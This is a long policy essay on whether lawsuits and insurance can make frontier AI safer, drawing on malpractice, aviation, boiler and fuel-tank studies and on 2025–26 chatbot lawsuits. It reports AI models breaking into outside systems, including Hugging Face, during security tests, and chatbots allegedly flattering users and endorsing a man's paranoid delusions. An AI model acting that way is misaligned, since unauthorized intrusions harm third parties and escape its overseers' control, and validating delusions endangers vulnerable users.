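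Comparing military with civilian hospitals would be misleading, because they differ in other ways. Frakes, Gruber and Justicz (2023), for example, found in *Public and Private Options in Practice* that childbirth outcomes were notably better off base. Frakes and Gruber therefore used family members and other patients who could sue in either place as a control group. If active-duty patients received less treatment on base than off, by a wider margin than the control group, the lack of liability was the likely cause. They also used the closure of 15 military hospitals, which moved some patients into civilian care regardless of their preference.

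Both approaches produced similar results. Patients who could not sue received about 5 per cent less inpatient care, measured by cost. They also had 22 per cent less diagnostic testing, according to NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), a summary of the research. Frakes and Gruber found no measurable increase in deaths, readmissions or safety incidents.

The patients were younger and fitter than most, though. The online appendix to *Defensive Medicine*, which covers about 2.5 million hospital stays, shows that only 0.84 per cent of patients died within a year and 1.54 per cent suffered a recorded safety incident. Less testing might do more harm to sicker people. Military doctors are also more likely to be salaried, so they may respond to lawsuits differently from doctors who earn a fee for each test.

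The study is good evidence that liability changes what doctors do, since removing it led them to order far fewer tests. It is also evidence that the change may not make anyone safer. A doctor loses little by ordering an extra scan, and it looks good in court whether or not the patient needs it. An AI developer could similarly respond to lawsuits by paying for evaluations that would impress a jury but teach the developer little.

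The standard of care the law sets for doctors may matter more than the damages they face. Frakes and Jena (2016), in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, found signs that treatment improved when states began to hold doctors to higher clinical standards. Courtemanche and Garuccio note that the improvement came in areas where care had been poor, and that there was no detectable change where it was already good. Frakes and Jena found no decline in quality after states capped damages. If they are right, a clear and demanding standard can help even when the potential damages are modest.

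### Small aircraft

By the early 1990s, lawsuits had become a serious problem for American makers of small private aircraft. A maker could face a lawsuit over any plane it had ever sold. Cessna, Beech and Piper had been building planes since around 1930, and owners were still flying thousands built in the 1930s and 1940s. Cessna and Beech stopped making small planes, and Piper went bankrupt.

Nelson and Drews (2008) argue in *Strict Product Liability and Safety* that strict product liability made flying more dangerous. Aircraft makers' liability costs rose by 775 per cent between 1976 and 1986. Nelson and Drews blame these costs for a 90 per cent fall in sales of new planes, which left pilots flying older ones. They estimate that the ageing fleet raised the accident rate by 25 to 35 per cent between 1981 and 2000. High prices also led some people to build their own planes, which crash more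 often. Liability may not fully explain the collapse in sales, since the early 1980s also brought a deep recession and very high interest rates. But the mechanism is plausible and could apply to AI if lawsuits raised the price of models from established developers and users moved to models whose makers no court could reach.

In 1994 Congress passed the General Aviation Revitalization Act, which ended manufacturers' liability for small planes more than 18 years old. Helland and Tabarrok saw that the law had created an unusually clean natural experiment. Manufacturers couldn't redesign planes they had already sold, so any change in those planes' accidents after owners and pilots lost the right to sue had to come from the owners and pilots themselves.

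They followed 20,000 aircraft from 1982 to 2003, oversampling those that had crashed and weighting the results to match the whole fleet. After adjusting for age, model and year of manufacture, they found that the yearly chance of an accident fell by about 11 per cent, from a base of 0.74 per cent, once a plane was no longer covered by liability. Among planes that turned 18 after the law had passed, the fall was about 11.5 per cent. As a check, they repeated the analysis as if Congress had passed the law in 1987, and the effect disappeared. A narrower comparison of 17-year-old and 19-year-old planes suggested a fall of about 15 per cent, but it was too imprecise to be conclusive. Tabarrok gives the estimate in their published version, from 2012, as 13.6 per cent in Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013).

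Owners retired more of their old planes, and pilots flew much less at night, wore seat belts more often and filed more flight plans, as one would expect of people who now had to bear the losses from a crash themselves. Pilots' associations had lobbied for the law, even though it took away their members' right to sue, because they wanted manufacturers to start making planes again. Cessna, Beech and Piper all did.

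It is less clear how many lives the law saved. The 2008 paper estimates the reduction at about 150 accidents and 58 deaths a year, assuming that fatal crashes fell in proportion to the rest. But when Helland and Tabarrok separated accidents by severity, they found a decline only in minor ones, and it was so large that they doubted it. Tabarrok later reported that major accidents not involving mechanical failure also declined.

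This study measures how owners behave when makers' care is fixed, so it can't show whether the threat of lawsuits had led Cessna to design safer planes. It therefore doesn't establish that liability makes products more dangerous. Helland and Tabarrok also warn against applying the result too widely, since aviation is heavily regulated and pilots have plenty of safety information. A bystander has few ways to avoid an AI accident that are comparable to a pilot's choice not to fly at night.

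### The quarrel over product liability

The economists A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell made a broader case against lawsuits in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010). They argued that lawsuits add little for widely sold products because makers with bad safety records already lose customers, regulators set minimum standards, and many injured people have their own insurance. They estimated that the two sides and the courts spend about a dollar on legal and administrative costs for every dollar victims receive. They found little evidence in studies of small aircraft, cars and a childhood vaccine that liability had made the products safer.

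In *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* (2010), the law professors John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky replied that Polinsky and Shavell had misread the evidence and were wrong to treat a lack of clear statistical proof as a sign that liability doesn't deter. They also objected to judging the law only by accident rates and costs. In their view, tort law gives an injured person the power to hold a wrongdoer to account, which is valuable even if it doesn't make products safer. Polinsky and Shavell answered in the same journal that scepticism was still justified.

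Goldberg and Zipursky are right that tort liability may have an effect even if the evidence for one is weak, but a system that costs about a dollar to deliver a dollar of compensation needs some positive evidence in its favour. For AI, it matters more that Polinsky and Shavell's argument relies on pressure from two other sources, customers and regulators. Customers do little to protect third parties, and someone who thinks regulators are ignorant or captured can't dismiss lawsuits on the ground that regulators are already doing the job.

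### Where lawsuits are likely to improve safety

The studies conflict partly because they measure different things. Zabinski and Black counted non-fatal injuries after damages fell, Frakes and Gruber followed mostly healthy patients who had no right to sue, and Helland and Tabarrok studied customers rather than manufacturers. Evidence from car accidents also conflicts. Under no-fault laws, injured people collect from an insurer and largely give up the right to sue careless drivers. Engstrom reports that some researchers found a marked rise in road deaths after New Zealand and Quebec adopted such laws, while others found no effect in American states. Van Rooij and Brownlee reviewed research across many fields in *Does Tort Deter?* and called the evidence inconclusive.

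Still, the differences between these industries suggest that lawsuits are more likely to help when the victim can't prevent the accident. A pilot has much control over whether a plane crashes, so making the manufacturer pay weakens an important safeguard, the pilot's own care. A patient under anaesthetic has no control over what happens, and neither does a hospital that a rogue model attacks. In this respect, liability suits AI harm to third parties better than it suited small aircraft.

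Lawsuits also need to be common enough, and cost the careless party enough, to change the calculation in the $5 billion example. Malpractice law does badly on both counts, because few victims sue and insurers spread the cost across careful and careless doctors. A frontier developer is a large, conspicuous defendant, and a single serious accident could produce thousands of claims. But victims who can't work out which model hurt them will be worse off than patients, who at least know which hospital they were in.

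Liability may add little to safety where people already have other reasons to be careful. Doctors have professional and moral reasons to avoid hurting patients, and pilots don't want to die. Liability can add more where the people in danger are strangers to those creating the risk and no agency is watching closely.

Finally, a company has to be able to act on the threat of liability. Liability for a plane built in 1940 could raise the price of a new one, but it couldn't improve the old one. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can monitor it, correct it or switch it off while it is in use. If the developer publishes the model for anyone to download, its position is closer to Cessna's, because it can do little about the copies after release. Liability can still make the developer more careful beforehand.

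## Suing AI companies under present law

Most of the best-known injury suits against AI developers come from chatbot users or their families and rely mainly on state tort law that long predates chatbots. A plaintiff who alleges negligence has to prove duty, breach, causation and damage. If a chatbot counts as a product, she can also sue under strict product liability, where she has to prove a defect instead of carelessness.

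### The main cases

The first big ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after becoming attached to a chatbot on Character.AI, an app whose bots can imitate fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of her claims. She even let the case against Google go ahead (Rinkerman 2026, *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers*). Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology and computing power to the app, which could make it liable as the maker of a defective component.

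At that stage of a case, the judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks only whether they would amount to a valid claim. Conway therefore did not find that the app was defective or that it had caused the boy's death. The two companies agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury had decided either question, on largely undisclosed terms. The court dismissed the suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Nolan (2026) reported in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* that the companies had also agreed in principle to settle several other families' suits.

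Goldman (2025), in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, correctly predicted that Conway's ruling would lead lawyers to bring more cases. He thought early wins like Garcia's might give plaintiffs false hope, or that plaintiffs' lawyers might destroy the AI industry.

OpenAI now faces most of the prominent lawsuits of this kind. The parents of Adam Raine, the 16-year-old whose death CSIS cites, sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025. They allege negligence and strict product liability, and later added claims of intentional misconduct to seek punitive damages, according to *AI Litigation Roundup* (Ryan, Baptista and Lee, 2026). OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death.

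In the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), dated 3 February, Judge Stephen Murphy grouped *Raine v. OpenAI* with 11 similar cases in San Francisco as JCCP 5431, the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. This lets one judge settle their shared disputes about law and evidence once. OpenAI supported the move and the Raines opposed it. Murphy also paused all 12 cases until a trial judge took over. In August, Ryan and colleagues expected the AI product cases to produce rulings in late 2026 that could end some claims without a trial. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents many of the plaintiffs, announced three more suits in October and expected them to join the group.

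One of the 12 is about Suzanne Adams, whose son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself in August 2025. Lawyers for both estates argue that ChatGPT fed his delusions, including a belief that she was spying on him. Her estate sued in the California court and his in a federal one. OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause the son's case because the other was already under way. Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026, writing that whether ChatGPT caused Adams's death is not necessarily the same question as whether it caused Soelberg's suicide (The Answer San Diego, *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). The distinction matters because Adams was a third party to her son's conversations with the chatbot. Seeborg did not decide whether ChatGPT was defective.

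State governments have also sued OpenAI. Florida's attorney general did so in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October. Their main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They cite the age ratings of OpenAI's app and a pledge to spend more computing power on safety research, which they say the company did not keep. These are mostly consumer-protection claims rather than torts, so the states generally don't have to prove how a particular person was harmed. A sceptic who fears political abuse may not trust an attorney general much more than a regulator, but an attorney general has to persuade a judge.

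### Is a chatbot a product?

Strict product liability covers products but not services, so whether an AI system counts as a product matters a great deal to both sides. Character Technologies argued that its app was a service that delivered ideas, and courts generally don't treat ideas or words as products. In *Wilson v. Midway Games* (2002), a mother blamed the video game *Mortal Kombat* for inspiring a player to stab her son. The court ruled against her because the alleged harm came from the game's expressive content.

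Conway treated the app as a product where Garcia's claims arose from defects in its design, but not where they arose from ideas expressed within it. She relied partly on a Florida case over a Lyft driver who hit someone, in which the judge treated the Lyft app as a product. Under this approach, a missing age check could be a defect, while a bleak remark about life might not be.

It will be hard to separate a chatbot's design from its words, because the design produces the words. If a developer trains a model to agree with users and it then agrees with a man's delusions, a plaintiff can describe the problem as a design choice, while the developer can describe it as words. Google has argued in its own defence that chatbots' changing outputs are unsuitable targets for product liability, according to Law360's *Mealey's Artificial Intelligence* (2026). OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software-based service"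 in its court filings.

Judges have already disagreed about how product liability law applies to social media. In 2023 a California state judge dismissed a design claim against Facebook, finding it more like a service than a product, while a federal judge in the same state examined social media platforms feature by feature. *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (National Law Review, 2026) compares the two decisions. The federal judge's approach has since looked promising for plaintiffs. *Meta, Uber Verdicts Top Product Liability Trials* (Field, 2026) reports that juries returned verdicts against Meta and Google in early 2026 in cases about whether their platforms' design harms young users.

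A plaintiff who loses this argument can still sue for negligence, though that is harder to prove.

### Users who misuse the model

Developers also argue that they owed no duty to prevent what a user did. In April 2025 a gunman attacked Florida State University, allegedly after ChatGPT had helped him choose weapons and a busy time of day. Vandana Joshi, who represents the estate of one of the dead, sued OpenAI. The company replied that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

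American courts are generally reluctant to hold one person liable for another's crime. Joshi's lawyers try to overcome this by claiming "negligent entrustment", which makes people liable for handing a dangerous object to someone unfit to use it. They argue that OpenAI could have restricted or closed the gunman's account. The comparison is imperfect because someone who lends a gun usually knows the borrower, while OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users. It is more persuasive if OpenAI's own systems had flagged the gunman's conversations.

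A developer is in an even weaker position once it has received a warning. In April 2026 a woman told a San Francisco court that her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. OpenAI said it had suspended his account as soon as it heard about him. Judge Harold Kahn ordered the company to keep the account locked until a further hearing and to give her lawyers his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. If knowledge creates a duty, a developer that looks for dangerous users takes on more legal risk than one that doesn't. This discourages developers from looking, unless courts also penalise the failure to look.

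OpenAI has also raised misuse as a defence against the Raines' claims, arguing that their son used ChatGPT in ways its terms forbade. That defence is weaker for a mass-market product. Makers generally have to allow for misuse they can foresee, and a company with so many teenage users can foresee that some will ask about suicide.

### Speech and Section 230

Character Technologies' other main defence was the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The company compared Garcia's suit to failed suits that blamed music, films and video games for suicides and violence. Conway accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared to hold" that a language model's output is speech. The free-speech group FIRE calls her analysis cursory in its case summary, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. Conway refused to allow an immediate appeal, and the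 settlement then ruled out a later one.

FIRE has a point, because a chatbot's answer consists of words and people use it much as they use a book. But the Constitution doesn't protect all speech from tort law. A company can be liable for defamation, for example, and Garcia's claims about age checks or missing warnings don't depend on punishing any particular idea.

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from most civil claims over content that other people post, and it has saved social media companies from many lawsuits. It fits chatbots less well, because ChatGPT composes its answers instead of displaying another user's post. A developer could reply that the model only rearranges what it learned from other people's writing, or that the user's questions shaped the answer. Conway did not rule on whether Section 230 applied, according to Bloomberg Government's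 *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability*. Joshi's lawyers tried to rebut a Section 230 defence in their first filing.

### Proving a defect in an opaque model

To show that a product's design is defective, a plaintiff often has to describe a safer design that the maker could feasibly have used. An expert can point to a car's misplaced fuel tank, but no engineer wrote a language model's harmful sentence or the rule that produced it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in 2025 that when a model summarises a document, "we have no idea, at a specific or precise level" why it chooses certain words.

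This helps defendants less than one might expect, because the plaintiffs in the California cases don't need to explain individual words. They complain about ChatGPT's long-term memory of intimate details, its imitation of human empathy and its tendency to flatter, all of which OpenAI could change. Joshi's lawyers say the company should have had a way to pass dangerous conversations to a human. Soelberg's lawyers use another test, arguing that a reasonable consumer wouldn't expect a chatbot to endorse paranoid delusions, according to the Daily Journal. A jury can judge that without understanding how the model works.

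OpenAI has won one case by showing what precautions it took. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia court ruled in May 2025 that the company had not defamed a man about whom ChatGPT made up false statements. The court gave weight to OpenAI's accuracy warnings and its efforts to reduce invented answers. The case was easy because the person who received the statements knew they were false and never repeated them. Even so, Ryan and colleagues, who are defence lawyers, conclude from it that companies should document their safety tests, guardrails and design choices. Following this advice could make developers more careful, or it could improve only their record-keeping.

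### What caused the death?

Suicide cases are hard to win because the plaintiff has to show that the chatbot made a difference. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI said in November 2025 that ChatGPT had told Adam Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it. His parents will lose if a jury believes he would have died anyway. They may still win, despite his earlier troubles, if it believes that ChatGPT turned his suicidal thoughts into a plan, because a defendant can be liable for worsening a vulnerable person's condition.

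Both sides will argue from an unusually full record. OpenAI, for example, has the transcripts of Raine's conversations. OpenAI (2025) said that it gave them to the court under seal and that his family then chose to keep only part of them secret. Shavell worried about precautions that a court can't observe. Chat logs reduce that problem because they show what a model said, but they don't show what its developer left out of the safety testing.

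Failure-to-warn claims give plaintiffs another way to prove causation. Garcia said she would have kept her son off the app if she had known its dangers, and Conway thought this was enough to let the claim proceed. A warning wouldn't have helped Suzanne Adams, though, unless her son had heeded it or somebody had warned her directly.

### Have the suits changed the products?

Character.AI announced in October 2025, a year after Garcia sued, that it would stop under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its bots. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, about a month after the Raines sued. Both changes address complaints the plaintiffs made, and the timing suggests that the suits helped prompt the changes.

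The companies were also under other pressure. The think tank AEI points out that the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer-protection agency, opened an inquiry into companion chatbots that same September. California legislators were also working on a companion chatbot law, which took effect in January 2026. Bad publicity must have mattered too, although the lawsuits produced much of it. Nobody has yet separated the effects of these pressures in the way that Zabinski and Black tried to separate the effect of damages caps, and doing so would be hard with only two companies to study.

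### Europe's answer

The European Union has settled by statute some questions that American judges still disagree about. Under its revised Product Liability Directive, software, including AI systems, is a product. EU countries must apply the new rules to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person doesn't have to prove negligence, and "medically recognised" psychological harm counts as injury.

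The directive also helps claimants when a product is opaque. Once a claimant presents a plausible case, a judge can order the developer to disclose evidence. If the developer refuses, the judge presumes that the product was defective. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the judge can presume a defect, a causal link or both, if the claimant shows they are likely. The developer may try to rebut the presumption.

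Two limits matter for frontier AI. First, a developer can usually escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, which is a generous defence in a field where so little is known. Second, only individuals can claim. If a model attacked a hospital's computers, the company that runs the hospital could not claim, but a patient injured as a result might be able to.

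A second proposal, the European Commission's 2022 AI Liability Directive, would have covered more victims. It would have helped both people and businesses with fault-based claims to obtain evidence and to link a developer's fault to what its system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Businesses therefore have to rely on each country's ordinary tort law.

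### When a model breaks into a stranger's computers

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was the first of several. By 9 September Anthropic had disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into outside systems during security tests, as it explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. Its staff had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

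If Hugging Face sued OpenAI, OpenAI could not use several of the usual defences, because there was no user to blame and a break-in is hardly speech or a third party's post. Hugging Face could make a good case that OpenAI owed it a duty of care and breached that duty, since anyone who tests a model's ability to hack can foresee that it might hack something real. Strict product liability would be a poor fit because OpenAI was running an internal test and had not sold anyone the system that did the damage. Hugging Face would probably have to rely on negligence, unless a court extended strict liability to such tests.

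Causation would be fairly easy to prove, but only because OpenAI has admitted its part. A less candid developer, or a criminal using a downloaded model, might never have come forward.

The main problem is showing damage that a court will compensate. If the intruder broke nothing and stole nothing of value, the loss is mostly the time that staff and consultants spent investigating, and American courts often refuse to make careless defendants pay for purely financial losses to strangers. A claim for trespass to property could fail for a similar reason. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), the California Supreme Court rejected such a claim over a former employee's mass emails because they had neither damaged Intel's computers nor impaired them. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets victims recover the cost of responding to an intrusion if they have lost at least $5,000 in a year, but it applies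 to people who enter a computer intentionally, and OpenAI's staff presumably didn't intend the intrusion. The Act also rules out claims for negligent software design.

Even if Hugging Face won, OpenAI might owe it no more than the cost of the clean-up, a trivial sum for a company of that size. The award would not reflect how much worse the attack could have been. Weil would use punitive damages to account for that risk. A victim with a small loss may not sue at all, particularly if it hopes to do business with the developer.

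State governments have less of this problem because they can seek penalties without having lost anything themselves. The October suits refer to OpenAI's admissions about Hugging Face, and Iowa added a separate claim over the testing of autonomous agents, as Bernard and Hendrix note. Iowa's case may therefore test the law on these incidents before any victim's case does.

People who suffer indirect losses could find it harder still. A California appeals court has refused to revive claims by four school districts that blamed social media companies for harming children's mental health, according to Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*, although juries have found against those companies in cases brought by injured users. If an AI accident closed a port for a week, thousands of businesses could be in a position more like the schools' than the injured users'.

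### Suing before anyone is hurt

Courts can sometimes act before harm occurs by issuing an injunction, an order to do or stop doing something. Judge Kahn did so on a small scale when he kept the alleged stalker's account locked.

On 12 November 2026, a group of non-profits including the consumer advocacy organisation Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*. The non-profits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote the companies' leaders, who have warned that the technology could threaten humanity.

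Those warnings make it hard for the defendants to call the danger imaginary, but the plaintiffs still face serious obstacles. Private parties who sue under California's unfair competition law must have lost money or property themselves. Non-profits may be able to meet this condition, since the state's Supreme Court held in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023) that staff time diverted to fighting an unlawful practice can count. The plaintiffs would then have to identify an unfair practice and persuade a judge that halting an industry is a proportionate remedy. Kahn had to consider only one account and one frightened woman, whereas these plaintiffs allege a harm to everyone that has not yet happened.

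The suit is also an odd one for a sceptic of regulators to support, because if the plaintiffs won, a judge would have to do a regulator's job. The judge would decide which models are too advanced, what counts as developing them and when the companies may start again, with less technical help than an agency has and no staff to inspect data centres.

### Centrepiece or gap-filler

Weil disagrees with the scholars Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung about how large a role tort law should play. By Weil's account, they see it as useful but subsidiary, a way to fill gaps until governments regulate frontier AI properly. They doubt that it can deal with very large harms. They also worry that legal doctrine changes too slowly to keep up with the technology, that some developers will proceed carelessly however much they stand to lose, and that strict liability could hinder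 innovation.

Weil wants liability to be the main policy, with others supplementing it. He argues that regulators have to estimate the size of the risk and the cost of each precaution before anything has gone wrong, while a jury can look at how a particular system failed. He also thinks rules work well for enforcing established precautions but badly for making companies look for new ones.

He largely concedes that judges are slow and asks legislators to set the liability rules early, because a clear statute could change developers' behaviour before anyone has won a case. The slow progress of the California suits supports him. More than a year after the Raines sued, OpenAI's lawyers can still reasonably hope the courts will find that ChatGPT isn't a product. To deal with reckless developers, he would require insurance that scales with a model's dangerous capabilities, so that the insurer,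 a more cautious company, has a say in what they do.

Weil's proposal therefore needs more than courts, since it requires a new statute and officials to enforce the insurance requirement. Someone who distrusts agencies may still prefer it to licensing, because the officials would check a company's finances rather than the safety of its code.

Weil acknowledges that liability has limits. It works badly if no smaller accidents that people could sue over come before a catastrophe. The cheapest way to prevent small accidents may do little to prevent large ones. A developer may be unable to protect its model from a hostile government's hackers, however much it would owe if they stole it. Some harms also have no plausible defendant. For example, if Meta published a model that helped Chinese laboratories catch up, and OpenAI then cut corners to stay ahead and caused an accident, no court would make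 Meta pay. Weil accepts that this last problem may call for direct regulation of openly published models.

The intrusions of 2026 give each side some support. They are the sort of smaller accident that Weil hoped would precede a catastrophe, they could be traced once the developers admitted to them, and several companies had them within a few months. But under present law, developers pay almost nothing for them. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung therefore have the stronger case about what tort law can do today, while Weil has the stronger case if legislators are willing to change it.

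## How insurers police the firms they cover

Weil wants developers to carry insurance partly because he expects insurers to restrain reckless clients. The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue think insurers are often better placed than officials to control risk. In a Cato Institute article condensed from their 2012 paper "Outsourcing Regulation", they argue that government regulators don't usually have better information than anyone else and don't earn more for doing the job well, whereas an insurer loses money if it misjudges a risk.

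Two other law professors, Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, disagree. They accept that insurers try to limit moral hazard, but think it is misleading to expect insurers to replace safety regulation or add much to it.

### The tools

Baker and Swedloff's *Regulation by Liability Insurance* lists seven kinds of tool, including pricing, contract design, claims handling and research. The most direct is a premium that varies with the client's risk. Suppose the company from the earlier example, which can spend $2 million a year to cut its expected harm from $10 million to $5 million, has full insurance. If the premium is $10 million whatever the company does, it loses $2 million by taking the precaution. If the insurer charges careful clients only $5 million, the company saves a net $3 million by taking it, just as it would if it paid the damages itself. To price this way, the insurer has to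 know whether the company took the precaution.

A deductible is the part of each loss that the client pays. It gives the client a reason to be careful even if the insurer can't see what the client does, but for rare disasters it has to be enormous. With a $500 million deductible, a precaution that lowers the yearly chance of an accident by 1 in 1,000 saves the client an average of only $500,000 a year. If the precaution costs $2 million a year, the deductible would have to exceed $2 billion to justify it on its own.

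Insurers therefore monitor their clients. American Nuclear Insurers, which covers nuclear power plants, employs nuclear engineers, visits the plants regularly and adjusts each premium according to what the inspectors find. Car insurers can use a device that records how their clients drive. Trout cites an American study in which the drivers who agreed to be monitored were already safer than others and then became 30 per cent safer.

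An insurer can also make a precaution a condition of cover, which is simpler than working out how big a discount to give for it. Cyber insurers, for example, may insist on multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity in addition to a password. If the client breaks the terms of the policy, the insurer may refuse to pay.

Exclusions and refusals to insure are cruder tools. A firm that can't insure an activity may give it up, especially if the law, a lender or a customer demands insurance. Or it may carry on without cover, in which case the exclusion protects only the insurer. CSIS describes insurers' recent exclusions of AI as "regulating by withdrawal".

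Insurers also pay for research that helps a whole industry, such as the electrical testing done by Underwriters Laboratories, and lobby for safety laws. American car insurers, for example, campaigned for compulsory airbags.

### Why insurers may not use them

These tools have to reduce risk by more than moral hazard increases it. Trout's test is whether people end up safer than they would be with liability alone, and he accepts that they often don't.

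Competition can make insurers less strict. An insurer that wants to win business quickly, especially in a new market, may charge too little and ask few questions. Safety work also has a free-rider problem. If an insurer sends engineers to a factory and halves its fire risk, a rival that paid for none of that work can offer the factory a cheaper policy. Abraham and Schwarcz use this problem to explain why competing insurers often invest little in prevention. The same reasoning applies to research, since any insurer can use a published finding.

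One solution is a single insurer. Trout cites research on Swiss housing insurance which found that monopoly insurers spent more on preventing losses. But those monopolies were public, so some people who distrust the state will dislike this solution. A monopoly could also hold safety back under a negligence rule, because research that improved the industry's normal practice would raise the standard of care that all the insurer's clients would have to meet.

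Liability insurers want to reduce claims, which they can do by making clients safer or by making them harder to sue without reducing harm. *The Dark Side of Insurance* (Avraham and Porat 2023) argues that insurers can even profit from a more dangerous world, because danger increases demand for insurance. A single insurer still gains from every accident it prevents while a policy is in force, so the worry is more plausible for the industry's lobbying than for its inspections.

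### Boilers and crash tests

Steam boilers are the classic example of insurers successfully policing the firms they cover. In April 1865, boilers exploded on the Mississippi steamboat *Sultana*, killing well over 1,000 people. The following year, engineers and businessmen in Connecticut founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company. Its inspectors examined boilers before the company would insure them, and regularly afterwards. Owners who ignored a serious defect could lose their cover. The company also published a magazine that listed explosions and discussed their causes, so engineers elsewhere could learn from them.

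The Hartford's inspectors had no power over owners who chose not to insure. More than 2,000 boilers exploded in the United States during the 1880s, so voluntary insurance clearly left many dangerous boilers in use. The number of boilers was growing quickly, however, so the total can't be used to work out how many explosions the inspectors prevented. Massachusetts introduced compulsory boiler rules after an explosion killed 58 people at a shoe factory in Brockton in 1905.

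Car insurers dealt with the free-rider problem by sharing the cost of research. In 1959 they founded what became the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, and they still fund it. Since 1995 the institute has crashed new cars into a barrier at 40 miles an hour, with only part of the front hitting it, and published a rating for each model. Its researchers found that drivers of cars rated "good" in this test were 46 per cent less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars rated "poor". For its side-impact test, the difference was 70 per cent.

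In 2012 the institute added a harder test, in which the front corner of the car hits an obstacle such as a tree or a pole. Only three of the first 11 cars got one of the top two ratings. Manufacturers soon improved their designs, but the institute had tested only the driver's side. In 2016 it tested the passenger's side of seven small sport utility vehicles with good ratings on the driver's side, and only one did equally well. Some manufacturers had evidently strengthened the side that the institute was going to hit. An AI developer could do much the same if an insurer disclosed in advance which dangerous behaviours it would test for.

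*Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) partly credits insurers' crash ratings and airbag campaign for a 90 per cent fall in American road deaths per mile over the twentieth century. The insurers' share must be modest, because most of the fall came before 1995, and roads, seat belts and medical care improved too. The ratings also worked mainly through car buyers, who want to survive a crash. A rating of how well an AI model protects strangers would give the model's buyers much less reason to switch to a safer one.

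### Fuel tanks

The strongest evidence for risk-based premiums comes from petrol stations. Underground tanks made of bare steel rust and leak, and the fuel can get into drinking water. In 1988 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued rules requiring owners to have at least $1 million of cover for each leak, from a private insurer or a state fund. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up funds. Owners typically paid such a fund about $100 a year per tank, however old or rusty the tank was, and most of the rest of the fund's money came from a fuel tax.

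By the mid-1990s the funds in Michigan and Illinois had run out of money. Illinois raised its fuel tax to rescue its fund, but Michigan closed its own to new claims, and from July 1995 tank owners there had to buy private insurance. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) used this difference to compare private insurers with state funds, drawing on records of about 236,000 tanks over 14 years.

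Private insurers charged more for riskier tanks. In 2004 one large insurer charged $185 a year to insure a new double-walled tank and $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. A leak raised the premium by 10 to 20 per cent. Over 30 years, choosing a double-walled tank would save an owner more than $5,300 in premiums at present value, and the tank cost only about $3,000 extra. Yin and colleagues compared three insurers' prices for 1997 and found that one insurer declined to cover an unprotected steel system from 1975.

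After the change, the share of Michigan's tanks that leaked fell by more than 20 per cent relative to neighbouring states. That prevented more than 3,000 leaks over eight years and saved about $400 million in clean-up costs. Owners had closed or replaced their worst tanks before they leaked.

Yin and colleagues think it unlikely that owners with private insurance were hiding leaks to keep their premiums down. Michigan inspected 30 to 40 per cent of its sites each year, officials checked the soil whenever an owner removed a tank, and failing to report a suspected leak could cost an owner $11,000 a day.

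The state funds, by contrast, could refuse to pay owners who broke the technical rules but seldom did. An EPA official explained that legislators saw the money as an entitlement and that refusing to pay would delay the clean-up. Sceptics of government can fairly cite this as a case where private firms enforced safety better than officials did. But the private insurers depended on the EPA, which required owners to insure, and on state inspectors, who made leaks hard to hide.

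### Car insurance

Compulsory car insurance produced a less encouraging result. *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Dehejia, 2003) covers all 50 American states and Washington, D.C., from 1970 to 1998, when most states made insurance compulsory. Moral hazard was hard to control because insurers couldn't watch the newly insured drivers on the road.

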